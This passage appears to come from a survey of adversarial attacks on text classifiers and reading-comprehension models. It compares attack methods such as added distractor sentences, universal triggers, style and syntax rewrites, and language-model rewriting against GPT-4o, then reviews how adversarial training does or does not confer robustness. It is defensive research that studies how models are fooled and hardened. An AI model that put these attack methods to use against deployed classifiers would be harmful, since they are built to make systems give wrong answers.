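The check changes which model looks most robust. Of the five models that received the texts second-hand, Bosun had the lowest raw rate over all tasks and the highest checked rate. When an edit changes the label, a model looks weak by the raw rate if it correctly changes its answer and strong if it wrongly keeps it.

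Because the input-level rate rises with the number of attempts, the researchers also ran Jev again on the unaltered inputs and on plain paraphrases. In all 16 groups of tasks, the attacks had a higher raw success rate than the reruns and a higher checked success rate than the paraphrases, so chance variation can't explain Jev's errors.

The checked rates may be too low or too high. If a valid text fools either of the two checking models, it doesn't count, so the true rate may be higher. A checker may also have memorised a public test such as SST-2 and give the original answer to a text whose label has changed, which would make the rate too high.

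People judged every altered text for the final benchmark. After selection for transfer and this review, 141 texts remained, and all 24 models not used in the selection made errors on some of them. The lowest error rate among the 30 models tested was 11.4%.

### The kinds of attack side by side

The success figures in this table are the results each attack is known for. They are not directly comparable because they come from different victim models and use different measures. "Scores" means the victim's confidence scores, and "label" means its top label alone.

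| Kind of attack | Access | Reported success | Human check | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor written for one passage (AddSent) | Answers, few queries | Mean F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 | One incompatible sentence in 100 | The added sentence contradicts the answer |
| Fixed tautology (Naik and colleagues) | None | Mean accuracy fell from 70.5% to between 47% and 53% | Expected label for 85% to 91% of pairs | The phrase is not a true tautology |
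| Fixed phrase found by search (NUTS) | White-box during the search | Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 83% to 9% | Naturalness only | The phrase expresses an opinion or adds a claim |
| Search near a sentence vector (Zhao and colleagues) | Label, many queries | 26% to 48% of film reviews | 3% kept their sentiment | The decoded sentence means something else |
| Search near token vectors (T-PGD) | Label, plus gradients of the attacker's own model | 94% to 97% of film reviews | Readers 68% accurate, 92% on originals | A small shift replaces a decisive word |
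| Vector search for an added sentence (T3) | White-box | Attacker's chosen rating for 99% of reviews | Readers' accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82 | The new sentence expresses an opinion or contradicts the answer |
| Changed product (CAT-Gen) | Scores | Accuracy fell from about 90% to 80% | None for labels | The decoder changes the opinion with the product |
| Changed syntax (SCPN) | Label | 42% to 65% of film reviews | 43% to 77% kept their label | The paraphrase drops words |
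| Changed style (StyleAdv) | Label, up to 50 queries | 91% to 96% of film reviews | 49.5% kept their sentiment | Style and sentiment share the same words |
| Trained generator (Xu and colleagues) | Grey-box | About 20% of Yelp reviews | 68% kept their sentiment | The text is too garbled to judge |
| Repeated rewriting (R&R) | Scores, thousands of queries | 63% of film reviews | Label rating of 0.85 out of 1 | A few new words reverse the opinion |
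| Rewriting by a language model (Dynamic Deceptor) | Label, up to eight rounds | 47% to 97% against GPT-4o | None | The rewrite removes the insult or false claim |
| Word replacement, for reference (nine attacks) | Mostly scores | Often above 80% | Readers 72% accurate, 89% on originals | A supposed synonym changes the meaning |

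## What retraining on the attacks achieves

An obvious remedy for adversarial examples is adversarial training, which means adding them to the training data with the original texts' labels and retraining the model. This usually raises accuracy on the attack. The model may have learned to handle the meaning of the text better, or only a shortcut specific to the attack, such as ignoring whatever comes last in a paragraph. To find out which, researchers have to change something about the attack that wouldn't matter to a careful reader, then test again.

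### Ignoring the last sentence

Jia and Liang ran the automatic steps of AddSent on the SQuAD training questions, leaving out the human editors because of the cost. They trained BiDAF on the resulting examples and the originals, then tested it on AddSent and on AddSentMod, a variant that puts the distractor at the front of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

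| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining gave the model almost no protection against AddSentMod, although that attack's distractors are no harder for a person to dismiss. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

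Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the two cues in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts each distractor at a random position and draws its fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. They trained a stronger model related to BiDAF on data that included 20% adversarial examples. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | SQuAD | Distractor at the end (AddSent) | At the front | At a random position | At the front, other fake answers (AddSentMod) |
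|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. The model had therefore relied much more on the distractor's position than on the fake answers. Training with AddSentDiverse removed both weaknesses but lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD by about one point.

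The model still had trouble with antonyms, so Wang and Bansal used WordNet to mark each word that had a synonym or antonym in the other text. With AddSentDiverse training, the marks raised the AddSent score to 78.9 and the SQuAD score to 84.5. Without adversarial training, they raised the AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6. The model apparently needed examples in which an antonym mattered before it could use the marks.

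All these tests turn the question into a statement the way AddSent does, so a model might have learned to reject sentences that resemble the question too closely. The steady score on ordinary SQuAD counts against this, because most answers there are in sentences that resemble the question. A direct test would remove the correct answer from a paragraph, then add a sentence in AddSent's style that gives it.

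### How few examples are enough?

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) used retraining to diagnose why a model fails on an attack. They took a model trained on ordinary data and trained it a little further on examples of one attack. If the model then does well on both the attack and ordinary inputs, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If it can't improve, they conclude that the model itself is too weak.

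Retraining one inference model on 100 examples of the tautologies "and true is true" and "and false is not true" was enough to close over 90% of the gap, with little change on ordinary pairs. This fits their first diagnosis, but the test pairs contained the same phrases as the training pairs, so a model that had learned to skip those few words would do equally well and might still fail on a new tautology.

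In the same study, retraining on 100 examples closed the whole gap on a test of numerical reasoning. That is too few sentence pairs to teach arithmetic, but the model could have learned a pattern instead, since three simple rules scored above 80% there. For example, 35% of the test's hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs were neutral.

Extra training on 400 examples with Jia and Liang's distractors closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model again relied on the distractor's fixed position. They used only attacked paragraphs for the extra training, whose last sentence never held the answer. A model that learned to ignore last sentences would miss some answers in ordinary paragraphs. Jia and Liang also trained on the original paragraphs, which may be why their model lost less than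 a point.

### Several distractors at once

In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) repeated the experiment with ELECTRA-Small and varied the number of distractors. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote five distractors for each question, following examples in AddSent's style. Adding one distractor to the end of the paragraph lowered the model's F1 from 83.9 to 29.2. Marcus then trained separate models on paragraphs with one to five distractors, always at the end.

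| Distractors per training paragraph | Test: one at the end | Two to five at the end | One at the front | Two to five at the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 84.2 | below 35 | 24.1 | below 26 |
| Four or five | above 75 | above 75 | below 40 | above 70 |

A model trained with one distractor was fully protected against one distractor in the same place but had almost no protection otherwise. On paragraphs with distractors at the front, it did worse than the model trained without distractors.

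Marcus concludes that enough distractors per example can make a model robust, but can't explain the failure on a single distractor at the front. The models trained on four or five distractors may have learned two cues, the end position and the presence of several similar sentences. Every test in the table except the one they failed contains at least one of these cues. Training with a random number of distractors in random positions would remove both. The 2026 paper *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* describes roughly this kind of training data for instructions. It adds one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to each example, so that training penalises a model that relies on position.

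Some of Marcus's distractors were also invalid. Of 100 errors that Marcus read, 29 involved a distractor that kept some of the question's nouns. One question asked what committees in the Scottish Parliament are, compared to other systems, and the distractor said they are "like elephants in the African savannah", which is absurd but answers the question. ELECTRA-Small's exact match score fell to 24.0 on Marcus's distractors, whereas Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh measured 54.0 for a model of the same size on the original AddSent examples. Invalid distractors may account for part of that difference. Training on them teaches a model to reject statements that answer the question, which is a different skill from ignoring irrelevant ones.

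### CAT-Gen's examples as training data

Wang and colleagues split the adversarial examples from CAT-Gen, which rewrites a review for another product category, into a training part and a held-out part. They did the same for two attacks that replace words, TextFooler and NL-adv, and trained a new sentiment classifier with each attack's training part. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Ordinary reviews | Held-out TextFooler | Held-out NL-adv | Held-out CAT-Gen |
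|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 91.9 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 49.3 |
| With TextFooler examples | 92.7 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 52.7 |
| With NL-adv examples | 92.2 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 51.2 |
| With CAT-Gen examples | 92.4 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 92.5 |

Training on examples from the two word-replacement attacks barely helped against CAT-Gen, and training on CAT-Gen's examples did not help against word replacement. Training on either word-replacement attack gave some protection against the other.

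The jump from 49.3% to 92.5% could be a real gain. If the old classifier had associated certain products with complaints, training on positive reviews of those products would weaken the association. But the retrained classifier could also have learned to recognise CAT-Gen's output and the labels that go with it, including wrong ones.

A little arithmetic narrows this down. Suppose the rewriting reversed the sentiment of a share r of the held-out reviews, and a classifier judges the sentiment of any review correctly with probability a. Its score against the original labels will be

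score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

If CAT-Gen reversed the sentiment of 30% of its examples (r = 30%), a classifier that read sentiment perfectly would score only 70%. It could score 92.5% only if r were at most 7.5%. So either CAT-Gen reversed very few labels, or the retrained classifier was using something other than sentiment. Nobody checked the labels, but in human checks of SCPN, which only changes syntax, between 23% and 57% of the successful film-review examples no longer had their original label. An r of 7.5% or less therefore seems optimistic, though not impossible.

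The choice of test examples makes a shortcut especially easy. Every held-out review had fooled the original classifier, and there are only two labels, so the assumed label is always the opposite of its answer. A new classifier could score 100% by recognising the generator's odd phrasing and reversing the original classifier's answer, without judging sentiment any better. It would still do well on ordinary reviews, which don't have that phrasing.

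Two tests would separate the explanations. The easier one uses the CAT-Gen rewrites that did not fool the original classifier, which were the majority. The retrained classifier would still get these right if it had become more robust, but would get them wrong if it had learned to reverse its answers on generated text. In the second test, people would label the held-out reviews. Where the rewriting reversed a review's sentiment, the classifier should agree with the people if it had become more robust, and with the assumed labels if it had learned the generator's mistakes. Testing it on reviews that a different program moved to another category, and that people labelled, would then show whether the gain extends beyond CAT-Gen's phrasing.

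### Training the attacker and the classifier together

Xu and colleagues built a defence into their grey-box attack, in which a trained generator produces adversarial reviews. They start with two copies of the classifier and keep one fixed as the generator's target. They train the other on the original reviews and the generator's latest versions of them, using the original labels for both. Training alternates one attacking step with two defending steps, so the adversarial examples change as the generator improves.

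They then ran four attacks on the resulting classifier and on two others trained the usual way, with examples from HotFlip or TextFooler. TYC is another white-box attack that replaces words.

| Classifier (accuracy in per cent) | No attack | Grey-box generator | HotFlip | TextFooler | TYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Trained on HotFlip examples | 96.6 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
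| Trained on TextFooler examples | 96.9 | 86.3 | 80.1 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
| Trained with the generator | 97.2 | 90.0 | 97.1 | 76.5 | 76.0 |

Training on HotFlip's examples made the classifier weaker against three of the attacks, including HotFlip. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of those examples. The result also shows why it matters to rerun an attack after retraining, since old examples can't reveal new weaknesses.

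The jointly trained classifier did best against every attack, but its gain varied widely. HotFlip almost stopped working, while TextFooler and TYC lost little of their effect. HotFlip uses the classifier's gradient to choose words, so it would also fail if training had only made the gradient less useful for that purpose, without making the classifier more robust. TextFooler doesn't use gradients, and the gain against it was 2.9 points. TYC does use them, but its output is largely gibberish, so accuracy on it has little to do with classifying real reviews.

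The 16-point gain against the generator is the least surprising, because the classifier had trained on that generator's output. The other three attacks replace words, so the experiment doesn't test whether the defence also works against an unfamiliar sentence-level attack. The training labels were also doubtful. The experiment used the generator without its copying step because this gave a better defence, but annotators had found that this version kept the original sentiment in only 64% of a small sample.

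Arockiaraj and colleagues also alternated attack and defence. In each of 100 rounds, they searched for new universal triggers to put in front of film reviews, then retrained the classifier with them. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed about the same (82.5% before and 83.9% after).

They conclude that the weakness came from the training data rather than the model. But the triggers always came first and could contain opinion words, so the classifier may have learned to discount the opening of a review, much as BiDAF learned to discount the last sentence. That fits the best result, which came from training only on reviews that might carry a trigger, with no separate copy of the original data. Putting the triggers at the end of the reviews would test this explanation.

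### Does the protection carry over?

One way to rule out a learned signature is to train a model without any added sentences. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) does this by making small, damaging changes to the word vectors during training. The standard form of the method raised RoBERTa's F1 by about 5% on AddSent and AddOneSent, and a version designed for reading comprehension added about 1%. The gain is small next to the 35 points Jia and Liang got on AddSent, but it can't come from learning the position or fake answers of added sentences, since the model saw none in training.

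More recent experiments use language models that solve problems instead of classifying texts. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic word problems from networks of linked quantities. They turned quantities that the solution doesn't need into distracting sentences, which never change the correct answer. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on problems of up to 15 steps and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

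| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16 to 22 steps, no distractors | 16 to 22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

The model scored only 18.6% on longer problems with distractors, but it did little better without them, so length was the main difficulty. The protection against distractors carried over to problems longer than any in training. Training on problems with many distractors also worked better than training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. However, the test distractors came from the same sentence templates as the training ones, so the model may have learned to handle those templates rather than irrelevant text in general.

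Lee and colleagues made a harder test by training on one collection of questions and testing on eleven others. The random documents and chats also came from different sources in training and testing, but a language model wrote the tailored distractors for both by the same procedure. The table gives average scores with tailored distractors for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Further training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
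|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Imitating correct answers | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Reward for a correct answer and for using the helpful passage | 33.4 | 44.4 |

Training models to imitate correct answers is closest to the retraining in the earlier studies, and it made both models worse. It lowered the average in eight of nine cases across three models and three kinds of distractor. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had.

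Reinforcement learning did better, especially when the model was also rewarded for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful passage. If only the answer is rewarded, a model gets the same reward whether it ignored the distractor, remembered the answer or guessed it. The extra reward also improved performance on clean inputs, so part of the gain may come from better general reasoning. For the larger model, the total gain was under three points.
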